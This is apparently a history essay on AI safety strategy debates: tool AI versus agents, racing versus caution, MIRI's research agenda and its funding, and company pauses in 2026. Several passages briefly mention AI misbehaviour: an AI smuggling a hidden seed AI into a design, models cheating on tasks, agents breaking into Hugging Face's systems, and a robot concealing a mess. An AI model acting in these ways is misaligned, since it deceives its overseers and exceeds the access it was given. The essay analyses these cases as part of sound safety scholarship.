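The value of checking an AI's work depends on what people can see, which participants in the 2013 meeting discussed at length. Yudkowsky imagined asking an AI to design a protein factory that would cure malaria. The AI's design includes a small seed AI, labeled a "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The users can't follow the explanation, but they go ahead because they want to cure malaria. Amodei answered that they could ask the AI to predict what would happen with and without the strange component, and that sooner or later the predictions would differ. Yudkowsky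 agreed that this might work, unless someone had forbidden the AI to look more than a year ahead, believing this made it safer. He said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because making an AI's workings transparent was easier than he thought. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate.

Yudkowsky thought that building a goalless AI that could answer general questions might take fifty years longer than building a Friendly AI. He expected AIs to help design themselves and did not see how an AI without goals could do that. Steinhardt and Amodei replied that compilers and proof assistants already helped programmers, and they thought a question-answering system that understood English was fairly plausible.

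By 2016 Karnofsky had become much more concerned about AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he explained that he had once assumed AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying, and had thought the distinction between tools and agents might be one of them. As he got to know the field, he concluded that no established discipline had the relevant expertise. This removed a reason to trust the experts' lack of concern, but it left open the possibility that a tool could be safe.

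### From tools to agents, and back

Language models have since supported some of each side's predictions. About a decade after the meeting, they could answer general questions in fluent English without first becoming agents that designed themselves. Steinhardt and Amodei were right that this was plausible, and Yudkowsky's fifty extra years now look far too pessimistic for systems at this level. He could still be right about a superintelligent question-answerer, and current models are not entirely free of goals, since companies train them to be helpful.

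Tallinn was right about how easily a tool becomes an agent. A basic language-model agent is a loop much like his master program. Software prompts the model for the next step, carries it out on a computer, returns the result to the model and repeats. Companies also train models by rewarding them for completing long tasks, which builds the pursuit of goals into the model as well as the loop. They now sell such agents widely, even though researchers, including some at those companies, have found that models cheat on their tasks. These sales are hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's belief that people would wait until they were very confident.

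In the 2012 comments, a system administrator described why he turned tools into agents. He first wrote a program that answered a question, and once its answers were reliable, he let it act with as little human input as possible, because his job was to automate work he didn't want to do by hand. Each time a person approves a suggestion unchanged, the approval seems more like a waste of time. An AI company that keeps its product a tool therefore has to persuade customers to keep doing work that a competitor's agent would do for them.

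Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues revived the non-agent approach in 2025. They proposed a "Scientist AI" designed to understand the world rather than to act in it or please people. One of its two main parts generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both track uncertainty, so the system can assign probabilities to several explanations without committing to one.

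Scientist AI goes further than Karnofsky's proposal, because his tool still searched for the action that best achieved a goal. In 2013 Yudkowsky had called the Google Maps version "immensely goal-oriented" for that reason, and thought a pure question-answerer was the more interesting case. Scientist AI avoids some of Yudkowsky's objections by leaving out the search for a best plan. Tallinn's objection still applies, since someone could put the system in a loop and ask it which action would most probably succeed.

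Bengio and his colleagues also suggested using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acts, the system would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. The limit would have to depend on how many actions the agent takes. If it is one in a thousand per action, an agent that takes ten thousand actions could cause ten harmful events on average without exceeding it. Someone also has to define harm precisely enough for the system to predict it.

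## Whether a cautious project can finish before its rivals

A team may work out how to build a safe AGI and still fail because somebody else has already switched on an unsafe one. Legg raised this problem in 2008, in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. The problem would remain even if someone could solve Friendliness without a concrete design, which Legg doubted.

### Legg's argument and the replies

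Legg thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. Yudkowsky's group was also one small team among many, and it was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. It was therefore unlikely to finish first, and if it didn't, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

He concluded that people should maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI. He thought it might not be hard to improve on what would otherwise happen, because most of the AI researchers he talked to considered AGI safety a "nuts" idea, even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would.

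Another commenter concluded from Legg's argument that if Yudkowsky's group was unlikely to finish first, "then we're all doomed". This was a fair reply, because even if the careful plan will probably fail, it doesn't follow that a less careful one will succeed.

Nesov argued that speed is worthless without a plan known to end well. A project that intends to launch only a Friendly AI cannot reach that goal sooner by leaving out Friendliness. He also doubted that precautions added at the last minute would help at all. Similarly, someone who knows 100 bits of a 150-bit key and discovers ten more still has only about one chance in a trillion of guessing the rest.

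Legg replied that a commitment to Friendly AI theory protects nobody if somebody else launches the first AGI, and Nesov agreed. Nesov also accepted that a safety team might persuade the leading project to stop and let the team work on the design. In his view, that would turn the leader into a Friendly AI project and take it out of the race.

Yudkowsky answered that researchers must stop thinking about their rivals to see what the problem requires. He suspected that AGI researchers who worried about losing the race could easily imagine headlines about a rival's success, but found it harder to imagine making a fatal mistake themselves. He wrote that in theory a person should be able to pay attention to both the problem and the time pressure, but "in practice, you won't."

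This may be good advice for concentrating, but it does not answer Legg, because a researcher who ignores time pressure can still run out of time. Carl Shulman, also in the thread, thought it could be correct to cut back on precautions because a rival was more reckless, but he warned that the argument goes wrong when people use it in a biased way. A team that uses it has to compare its own safety with its rivals', and it has an obvious motive to overrate its own.

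### When to stop researching

A commenter called Yvain took a middle position. He argued that a team that has studied Friendliness at all is more likely to build a safe machine than a competitor who has never considered it, so the team should keep studying only as long as it is confident it can still beat its competitors. He wanted to know how much research a team needs before going ahead at full speed has a better expected result than doing more research.

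A simple model with invented numbers shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that after *t* years of research the project has a 1 − e^(−*t*/10) chance of having a safe design, and that it can launch as soon as it stops. Rivals arrive at a rate of 5 per cent a year, so the chance that none has arrived by then is e^(−*t*/20). A rival's machine is safe with probability *r*. The overall chance of a good outcome is

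e^(−*t*/20) × (1 − e^(−*t*/10)) + (1 − e^(−*t*/20)) × *r*.

Another year of research improves the design's chance of being safe by about e^(−*t*/10)/10. It also brings a 5 per cent risk that a rival arrives, which would replace the project's chance of safety with the rival's. The project should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the expected loss:

e^(−*t*/10)/10 = 0.05 × (1 − e^(−*t*/10) − *r*), which gives e^(−*t*/10) = (1 − *r*)/3.

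If a rival's machine has only a 1 per cent chance of being safe, the best time to stop is after about 11 years. The project's design then has a 67 per cent chance of being safe, and the overall chance of a good outcome is 39 per cent. If the rival's machine has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, the best time to stop is after about 18 years. So more dangerous rivals are a reason to stop sooner, as Yvain's argument implies. A project that waits until its design is 99 per cent likely to be safe needs 46 years. By then there is a 90 per cent chance that a rival has arrived. With the more dangerous rivals, the overall chance of a good outcome falls from 39 per cent to about 11 per cent.

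Yvain observed that Yudkowsky seemed to have no plans to stop until he was completely satisfied, and so must have a lot of contempt for his competitors. In the model, such contempt corresponds to a lower rate of arrival for rivals. If that rate is 1 per cent a year instead of 5, the best time to stop is after 24 years, but if it is 20 per cent, the best time is after only four.

Yudkowsky had a low opinion of incautious rivals' abilities. Using himself as the example, he argued that in 2000 he was about as smart and knowledgeable as anyone could be while still charging ahead with an unsafe AI. More capable people would see the danger and slow down, while less capable people would lose time to vague and wasteful methods. He admitted that he was generalising from one data point. A later reader objected that intelligent people can have different values, citing oil executives who are good at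 achieving their goals and willing to risk other people's lives. The reader added that a moral person may also work for an institution that pushes them to serve its aims.

The model's most questionable assumption is that every year of research makes the design somewhat safer, with the early years helping most. Nesov's example of the key suggests that partial knowledge is worth almost nothing. Suppose the design has no chance of being safe until it has had 30 years of research, and is then certain to be safe. Stopping after 11 years would achieve nothing, so the project should work for the full 30, even though it has only a 22 per cent chance of finishing before a rival. Yvain and Nesov therefore disagreed about how quickly better understanding makes a design safer, and neither had a way to measure it.

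In the model, the project can also launch as soon as it stops researching, whereas Yudkowsky said that his past failures had so far kept him from writing any code. If construction takes another 20 years, the best time to stop researching stays the same, but with the more dangerous rivals the overall chance of a safe outcome falls from 39 to about 15 per cent. Raising the rivals' own chance of safety from 1 to 20 per cent would then double the overall chance. This is the strongest argument for Legg's policy, because a project that is unlikely to be first can do more good by producing something the winner will use, provided that such a thing exists.

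One reader later commented that if Yudkowsky finished his theory while someone else finished an AGI, they might be able to combine the two. Yudkowsky was not relying on this. At the 2013 strategy meeting, whose transcript Open Philanthropy hosts, he said that MIRI wanted to gather a community mainly of people who do research, rather than people who would influence somebody else.

### Slowing one kind of research and speeding up another

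The rivals' speed is fixed in the model, but policy might change it. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon 2012) recommended speeding up safety research and slowing down capabilities research. In his published dialogue with Wang, Muehlhauser called this "differential technological development" and complained that almost all the resources for AGI research were going to capabilities.

In the model, the chance of success depends only on the speed of the safety research relative to that of the rivals. Halving the rivals' rate of arrival raises the overall chance from 39 to 54 per cent, and so does doubling the speed of the safety research. Doing both raises it to 68 per cent. Work that speeds up the research and the rivals equally makes the outcome arrive sooner but no more likely to be good. Goertzel's prototypes might have this effect, because people who learn about machine ethics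 from an artificial toddler also learn how to build a more capable machine. His programme therefore helps only if it produces knowledge about ethics faster than knowledge about capability.

Wang rejected the recommendation. He thought it relied on a highly speculative picture of AGI, and that only actual AI research could show which kind of machine was possible. He wrote that banning research because of imaginary risks does as much damage as risky research. In his view, the Institute could promote its own approach and attract people to it, but should not ask others to slow down.

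A reader of the dialogue noticed that Wang had given a reason not to fund safety research, since he thought nobody could design a safe AGI, but "no argument at all" against cutting funds for capabilities. This is mostly right. Wang did argue that the risks were unproven, but he also thought nobody yet knew enough to draw firm conclusions, which is as much a reason for caution as for going ahead. To defend continuing at full speed, he needed to show that people would lose more by waiting than they might lose by being wrong about the risks.

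Goertzel tried to show this in his 2010 essay, which IEET published. He wrote that AGI might save lives, that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress whatever he or anyone else did, and that unaided human minds might be unable to cope with the other dangerous technologies already under development. In their paper on open-source AGI, Goertzel and Pitt later denied that the only alternatives to guaranteed Friendliness were "throttling AGI development" and plunging recklessly into the unknown.

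The argument from inevitability is weaker than it appears, because something inevitable can still arrive ten years later, which in the model is nearly as long as the whole research programme. A more serious argument against delay is that people would die in the meantime. Roughly 60 million people die each year, or about 0.75 per cent of a world population of about 8 billion. If AGI would end all death as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would save lives on balance only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that delay does nothing to reduce it, should agree with Goertzel. But someone who thinks a year of safety work would reduce the risk by several points should prefer to wait, even without counting future generations.

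Many people oppose a slowdown because they fear that someone less responsible would win the race. Katja Grace (2023) replied in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that one side can pull ahead and win a conventional arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Her argument is close to Nesov's point that there is no reason to hurry towards a bad outcome. It is most persuasive when all the competitors are about equally likely to lose control, and less so if one of them is much safer than the others.

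In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander, who had earlier written as Yvain, questioned whether the word "race" fits most technologies. The United States got nuclear weapons only a little before its enemies, and that lead was enough to win a world war, but nobody bases policy on winning a "car race" against China. Being first with AGI matters as much as Legg supposed only if the first machine or its owner gains a lasting advantage, which could happen in a hard takeoff. Without a hard takeoff, a country or company that came second could catch up, so it would have less reason to give up safety for speed.

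### The AGI Nanny

The last step of Goertzel's four-step programme included the option of an "AGI Nanny", which he later called an AI Nanny. He described it as a powerful but limited AGI that would keep things on the planet under control while people worked out how to create a good Singularity. He concluded that building one was probably possible, though he was not certain.

*Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) proposed an AI Nanny with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance. The Nanny might delay the Singularity until humanity understood it better, or prevent it forever. It would also reinterpret its goals when people asked, and hand over control to another AI at a time set in advance.

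The proposal shows that Goertzel, too, saw the value of buying time. Unlike Muehlhauser, he expected a machine to enforce the delay, because he did not believe people would stop voluntarily. But someone would have to build that machine first. It would need enough power to stop every other project, and it would also have to keep its goals, accept correction and eventually give up that power. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI.

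This objection may be slightly too strong, because a Nanny would only have to prevent certain things for a while, which does not require a complete account of what humanity ideally wants. Still, the remaining problems are among the hardest, and the Nanny has to work before the research it is meant to make time for is finished. In the earlier model with dangerous rivals, the project had a 39 per cent chance of success without a Nanny. Launching one at the start would improve on that only if it had a better than 39 per cent chance of working as intended and people then used the extra time well.

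### From DeepMind to the pauses of 2026

According to Wood, Legg's "Halloween Scenario" of October 2009 predicted that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain. Legg expected those with promising results to get access to the supercomputers of the time, but he expected there to be no practical theory of Friendly AI. Wood considered trying to move researchers from other kinds of AGI to Friendly AI, but thought this would be very hard because they worked independently in many parts of the world.

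In the same year, Legg proposed an organisation that would invest in several promising AGI teams, drop those that made no progress and develop general ideas about safety in the meantime. When one team came close to AGI, the organisation would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. He thought relying on a single, highly constrained project would almost certainly fail. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, which Google acquired in 2014, according to Edge's *Shane Legg*.

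Founding a laboratory gave Legg a chance to influence the first powerful AGI from inside, but it also added a competitor. If the model's 5 per cent rate of arrival comes from ten equal rivals, each with a 1 per cent chance of building a safe machine, an eleventh would need about a 50 per cent chance of building a safe one to make up for the time the cautious project loses. This calculation assumes that a cautious project exists and can build an AGI. Otherwise, adding a safer competitor would do much less harm.

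Legg had been right that many groups would be competing before anyone had a practical theory, though the leading systems of the early 2020s were language models rather than copies of the brain. Concern about safety also spread. Grace reported in Time that nearly half of the more than 550 AI researchers she had surveyed gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad result, such as human extinction, if anyone built high-level machine intelligence. Yudkowsky had hoped that people clever enough to build AGI would recognise the danger and stop, but several who recognised it, including Legg and Amodei, started companies to build AGI.

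The race also shaped these companies' safety policies. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy resembles Yvain's rule that the right amount of caution depends on how close the rivals are. It also has the weakness Shulman described, because the company judges both its own safety and its lead.

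A few months later, companies did pause some of their work, mostly after their own systems had caused trouble. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. That month, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported a broader pause at OpenAI, which said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards. These pauses count against Goertzel's claim that nobody would stop voluntarily. However, they were partial, and the competition continued. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

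Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, and a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" both asked for a more coordinated approach. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

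The other two steps need the agreement of competitors and governments, because a company that slows down alone does little to reduce the chance that a rival arrives first. Not all of them agreed. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company, Meta, had delayed a model over safety concerns. President Trump said later that month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

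## How the dispute shaped safety research agendas

A slowdown in AI development helps only if researchers use the extra time for work that makes AI safer, and the two camps disagreed about what that work was. From 2013, MIRI worked to develop the mathematics of ideal reasoners, while several of its critics turned to existing learning systems.

### MIRI's turn to mathematics

In 2012 Karnofsky refused to recommend the Singularity Institute to GiveWell's donors. Besides his objections about tool AI, he thought the Institute had too few impressive achievements and endorsements to justify its confidence in its own judgement. According to Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that Karnofsky later ran, the Institute had for several years mostly written about AI safety, tried to influence intellectuals and helped host a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it made technical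 research its main work.

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser explained the change differently at that year's strategy meeting, whose transcript Open Philanthropy hosts. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with Friendliness and probably never would, so MIRI had to do it. Muehlhauser partly agreed but also gave more practical reasons. He said technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy did, and he hoped those people would then think about strategy as well. He added that universities took technical work more seriously, and that other groups had taken over much of the strategic research and community-building that MIRI used to do.

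He also thought some strategic questions could only be answered through technical work. One was how much harder it would be to build a Friendly AI once people could build an unfriendly one. He expected to learn this not "from a philosopher's chair, but from trying to build the systems". This was consistent with Goertzel's view, although the work MIRI had begun was mathematical.

Yudkowsky's reasons imply that the mathematics would succeed only if it eventually led to a safe machine, while Muehlhauser's imply that it could be worth doing even if nobody ever used the theorems, as long as it brought able people into the field.

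The participants also disagreed about who could do the work. In MIRI's published summary, Yudkowsky said MIRI would have to solve 50 or 80 per cent of a problem before handing it to outsiders. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a plain-English description was enough, because academics are trained to turn such descriptions into formal problems.

In a January 2014 conversation summarised by MIRI (2014), Steinhardt also advised Muehlhauser to start with existing systems and work up to more complex ones, instead of thinking abstractly about what AGI would look like. Muehlhauser replied that people could not keep testing and adjusting a self-improving AGI. Steinhardt accepted that work on the easy problems might not help much with the hard ones, but he still thought it was the better way to make progress. He did not expect decision theory, one of MIRI's main subjects, to be relevant to AI safety. He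 suggested working on how to turn people's intuitive requirements into formal ones, and agreed that better tools for interpreting what a learning system is doing would help.

### The agent foundations agenda

MIRI published its programme on 23 December 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, described six topics:

- **Realistic world-models:** how a machine should learn about a world that contains the machine itself, and how it can find the things its goals refer to in its own model of that world.
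- **Decision theory:** how it should work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how it should assign probabilities to statements that follow from what it already knows but would take too long to work out.
- **Vingean reflection:** how it can justifiably trust a successor that is smarter than itself, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises.
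- **Error tolerance:** how to build a machine that has no incentive to resist or deceive the people who want to correct it, a property called corrigibility.
- **Value specification:** how a machine can learn what its operators value from examples that inevitably leave things out.

An example from decision theory shows why Soares and Fallenstein thought such basic questions were still open. Suppose a machine plays a game against an exact copy of itself, and each can cooperate or betray the other. If both cooperate, each gets $2. If both betray, each gets $1. If only one betrays, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Under standard causal reasoning, each machine treats the other's choice as fixed. Betrayal then always pays a dollar more, so both betray and get $1. But the copy is certain to make the same choice, so the only possible results are $2 each or $1 each. A better theory would have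 to account for this connection and define what counts as a copy, since the other machine might run the same method in a different programming language, or make the same choice only 98 per cent of the time.

Soares and Fallenstein used the example of chess to argue for theory first, much as Yudkowsky had used his ideal theorem-prover. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe concluded that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, a search through the tree of all possible games. No computer could carry it out in full, but programmers now knew what to approximate. MIRI wanted to describe a similar ideal solution for general intelligence.

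"Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" argued that testing alone would not be enough, because a search process can succeed in ways its designers never considered. It cited an experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio, which picked up a signal from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that left out those computers.

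The agenda was more modest than Yudkowsky's earlier statements in one important way. Soares and Fallenstein conceded a good deal to Legg and Wang by accepting that without a working design it was "difficult if not impossible" to begin most of the work of aligning a real machine. They claimed only that people could study in advance what problem the machine should solve. Explaining why a particular machine solves it would have to wait.

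They also acknowledged that application often comes before theory, and that someone might build a superintelligence from methods nobody understood. That was why they started early. The necessary theory might not appear in the normal course of AI research, so someone had to work on it deliberately.

MIRI chose problems that seemed tractable, that few others were studying, that mattered for safety in particular, and that people could not safely hand over to a machine. These criteria are sensible for a small institute, but a neglected, tractable problem may not be one that the first dangerous machine will have. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* raised the builders' usual objection, that safety and capability have to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype "immensely valuable in thinking about safety".

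### Research on the systems that existed

Meanwhile, the prototypes had come from deep learning rather than from the Institute's theory or OpenCog. In deep learning, a program repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections in a large neural network to reduce its errors. Researchers had worked on neural networks for decades, and in 2012 one won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Legg's laboratory, DeepMind, soon became one of the leaders in the field.

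Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Chris Olah published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with two other researchers in June 2016. Christiano, who had developed a probabilistic logic that began at a MIRI workshop in 2012, was now working on how machines could learn from human judgement. The paper described five problems, using a cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it to avoid damage, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees it. It might need more human feedback than people have time to give. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting. It might also apply habits it learned in an office to a factory, where they are dangerous.

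The last problem is a mild form of Yudkowsky's context change, and the hidden mess is an ordinary case of a machine satisfying its measure of success without doing the job. The main novelty was that researchers could create these failures in existing systems and measure whether a remedy worked. As Steinhardt and Amodei had recommended in 2013, the paper also described the problems in plain English and left much of the formal work to its readers.

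Christiano defended the approach more explicitly later that year in "Prosaic AI alignment". He used "prosaic" for an AGI that people might build without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, mainly by scaling up and combining existing methods. He thought such an AGI was plausible enough to prepare for. Researchers could already study its main ingredients, and it might arrive sooner than one that depended on unknown discoveries, leaving less time to make it safe.

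This approach answers Wang's complaint that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it works, but it does so by betting on one kind of machine. If AGI had turned out to need a completely different design, much of the work might have been wasted. MIRI bet on problems that almost any advanced machine would face, so its results might apply more widely but would be harder to apply to any particular machine.

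MIRI also paid attention to deep learning. Its *New paper* (2016) announced a second agenda in July, which surveyed eight research areas for advanced learning systems. MIRI planned to divide its research time about equally between this and the 2014 agenda. Its researchers still approached the subject differently from most of the field. In answers to public questions that MIRI (2016) posted that October, Jessica Taylor, who led the new programme, explained that they usually asked how to achieve a goal if they already had some powerful capability, and worried less about whether a method was practical to run.

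Amodei and Olah were among the founders of Anthropic in 2021. Two years later, the company explained its empirical approach in "Core Views on AI Safety". It expected some safety problems to appear only in large models and thought researchers would have to develop remedies by trying them, so it wanted to build such models itself. The company also allowed that alignment might prove practically impossible. It said its job would then be to produce evidence of this and warn the world not to build dangerous systems.

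Anthropic's position is close to Goertzel's four-step programme, including the last step, in which people decide whether to continue. But a company with customers and rivals now runs the experiments, and it has much more to lose by stopping.

### How the funders judged the theory

Karnofsky's attitude to MIRI softened before his opinion of its research improved. In January 2014 he told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that they did not "see eye to eye on AI", but that funding work on AI risk was possible (MIRI, *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky*, 2014).

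In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all from the agent foundations agenda. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the work. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

The reviewers mostly found the results technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce roughly the whole set in one to three years. They made an exception for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on a proof system that reasons about itself. The paper's reviewer thought few computer scientists could have done that work. The advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial for reducing the risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially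 unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but decided against it because it had doubts about the research. MIRI (2016) still described the award as the largest grant it had received up to then. Open Philanthropy gave the money partly because it was unsure of its own verdict and partly to recognize MIRI's early work explaining why giving machines the right values is hard.

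The four advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei, who had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Two of them had argued against MIRI's strategy in 2013. Their technical judgement could still be sound, and the outside academics were not much more impressed with MIRI's work. But Open Philanthropy used the academics only to help judge MIRI's progress. Its view that MIRI's agenda was not very relevant came largely from the advisers, who had chosen a different agenda. Of the four, Christiano had thought about the subject longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

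MIRI had predicted that without time for much longer discussions, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence against the agenda. But MIRI could have used the same reasoning to dismiss almost any outside criticism, so it needed another way to show that it was making progress.

In 2016, the reviewers had seen only early results and an unpublished presentation of MIRI's work on logical induction. After MIRI released the full paper, an outstanding machine learning researcher gave it a very positive review, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Open Philanthropy then awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to provide about half its annual budget. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but thought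 there was now a much stronger case that the research had some real chance of being extremely valuable. In February 2019, it awarded MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

Dewey published his own assessment in 2017, concentrating on what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, which covers the first four topics on the 2014 agenda. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and standard decision theory were unsatisfactory, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no convincing account of what it was doing. But he doubted that MIRI's mathematics would provide one. He could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for an ideal reasoner had helped anyone predict or repair a fault in a real AI system.

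Dewey estimated that the work had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if researchers did little else. He lowered this to around 10 per cent after considering other research, especially Christiano's idea of training machines to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Both figures assume that MIRI would finish the theory. If it had only a 30 per cent chance of doing so in time, for example, the 10 per cent would fall to 3. A chance that small might still justify a small institute when the danger is extinction, but it does not support MIRI's belief that the theory was close to indispensable.

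A comment on *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes an argument for funding MIRI's research even if its assumptions were probably wrong. The research was useful to the field, according to this argument, because no other group was exploring that combination of assumptions. This is a good argument for having a minority of researchers work on theory, but theory first is the stronger claim that everyone else should wait for them.

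### "The Rocket Alignment Problem"

In MIRI's 2016 answers, Nate Soares, by then its executive director, traced much of the disagreement with Christiano to differing views on how hard it would be to align an AI without a correct, principled theory of how it does its abstract reasoning. He also said that MIRI and Open Philanthropy had not yet agreed on what their main disagreements were, and that he had overestimated how many concepts they shared.

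In October 2018, Yudkowsky tried a different kind of explanation in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue set in a world where people want to fly to the Moon but have not discovered calculus or Newton's laws. A critic asks a researcher at a mathematical institute why she studies imaginary cannonballs circling an Earth with no atmosphere, when real rockets explode and have to deal with wind. She replies that nobody yet knows where to point a rocket, even with no wind and a perfect engine. The cannonball is a simple case for resolving that confusion, and her institute does not claim that the Moon trip will involve cannonballs.

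The earlier essay *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* had used the same rocket comparison to separate three tasks: making a rocket that does not explode, choosing a landing site, and working out how to reach it. MIRI worked on the third. The dialogue defends this kind of work well against the complaint that Löb's theorem and perfect copies have nothing to do with real machines. An idealised problem can be worth solving because people cannot solve even the idealised version.

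Readers of the dialogue know that Newton's laws exist and that a small amount of mathematics explains both cannonballs and Moon rockets, but nobody knows whether general intelligence has a theory like that. Some readers complained for this sort of reason that the comparison unfairly favoured MIRI's position. Steam engines, by contrast, worked long before there was a general theory of them. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, and engineers spent a century improving such engines before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of them in 1824. Engineering as a whole could survive exploding boilers, so the case for theory first depends on how dangerous the early failures are, and the rocket comparison gives little evidence about that.

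*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes this work as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Part of the controversy arises because its supporters have expected different things from it. Some hope only to become less confused about reasoning and goals, so that builders can foresee and fix problems in whatever they build. This does not require exact equations. Others hope for a theory precise enough to build a machine from. Dewey's objection that real systems don't resemble the ideal ones damages the second hope more than the first.

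### The failed foundations and the move to policy

MIRI had begun another programme in 2017, which became its largest. It focused more on engineering than the 2014 agenda did, and MIRI kept most of it private. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes Soares's description of the part that most excited him, an attempt to find practical new foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on the usual methods of training neural networks.

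Soares wrote that by December 2020 this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that the work was going too slowly given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. MIRI was no more hopeful about most other people's proposals.

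Soares was writing about the directions begun in 2017, not agent foundations, though people sometimes treat his statement as MIRI's admission that agent foundations had failed. MIRI continued to support that older work. In the same report, it praised Scott Garrabrant's new framework for describing agents and Vanessa Kosoy's theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities one has considered. MIRI had not published most of the failed project, so outsiders cannot tell how far its failure counts against theory in general. The failure does show that the people most committed to finding an alternative to deep learning did not find one in about four years.

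One MIRI employee, speaking personally in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), said agent foundations had been clearly worthwhile because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee also thought an ambitious research push, which they dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet even though it had produced "(essentially) nothing".

At the start of 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI now thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In a poll the previous autumn, its researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people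 understood far more about it. One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength and that it should hire more people to do experiments.

The move follows naturally from theory first. If a machine is too dangerous to build without a theory, and nobody will have the theory soon, somebody has to stop people from building it. The move also reversed Yudkowsky's 2001 opposition to regulation. The new policy depends on the premises examined earlier, that early failures would be fatal and that experiments cannot provide enough warning. The slow pace of MIRI's own research adds no support for it.

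### Influence and coincidence

The evidence supports only a few cases in which one side's ideas led to the other's research. Open Philanthropy wrote that its conversations with MIRI contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk, which it later made one of its main areas. The theorists therefore helped persuade a major funder that the subject mattered, although the funder then doubted their approach.

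MIRI also influenced how other researchers described their problems. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Legg and several colleagues at DeepMind proposed training agents by having them learn what users want. They said they built on problem definitions from Soares and Fallenstein, MIRI's later work on machine learning, "Concrete Problems" and many others. "Concrete Problems" credited MIRI with studying several of the same issues more philosophically. In 2016, MIRI cited work on corrigibility by DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as evidence that its questions were useful.

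In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and others published a way to train an agent from people's choices between short video clips of its behaviour. They used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been hard to specify in code. Companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots. Christiano had earlier worked on MIRI's probabilistic logic, but the training method doesn't use it, so the order of events does not show that one led to the other.

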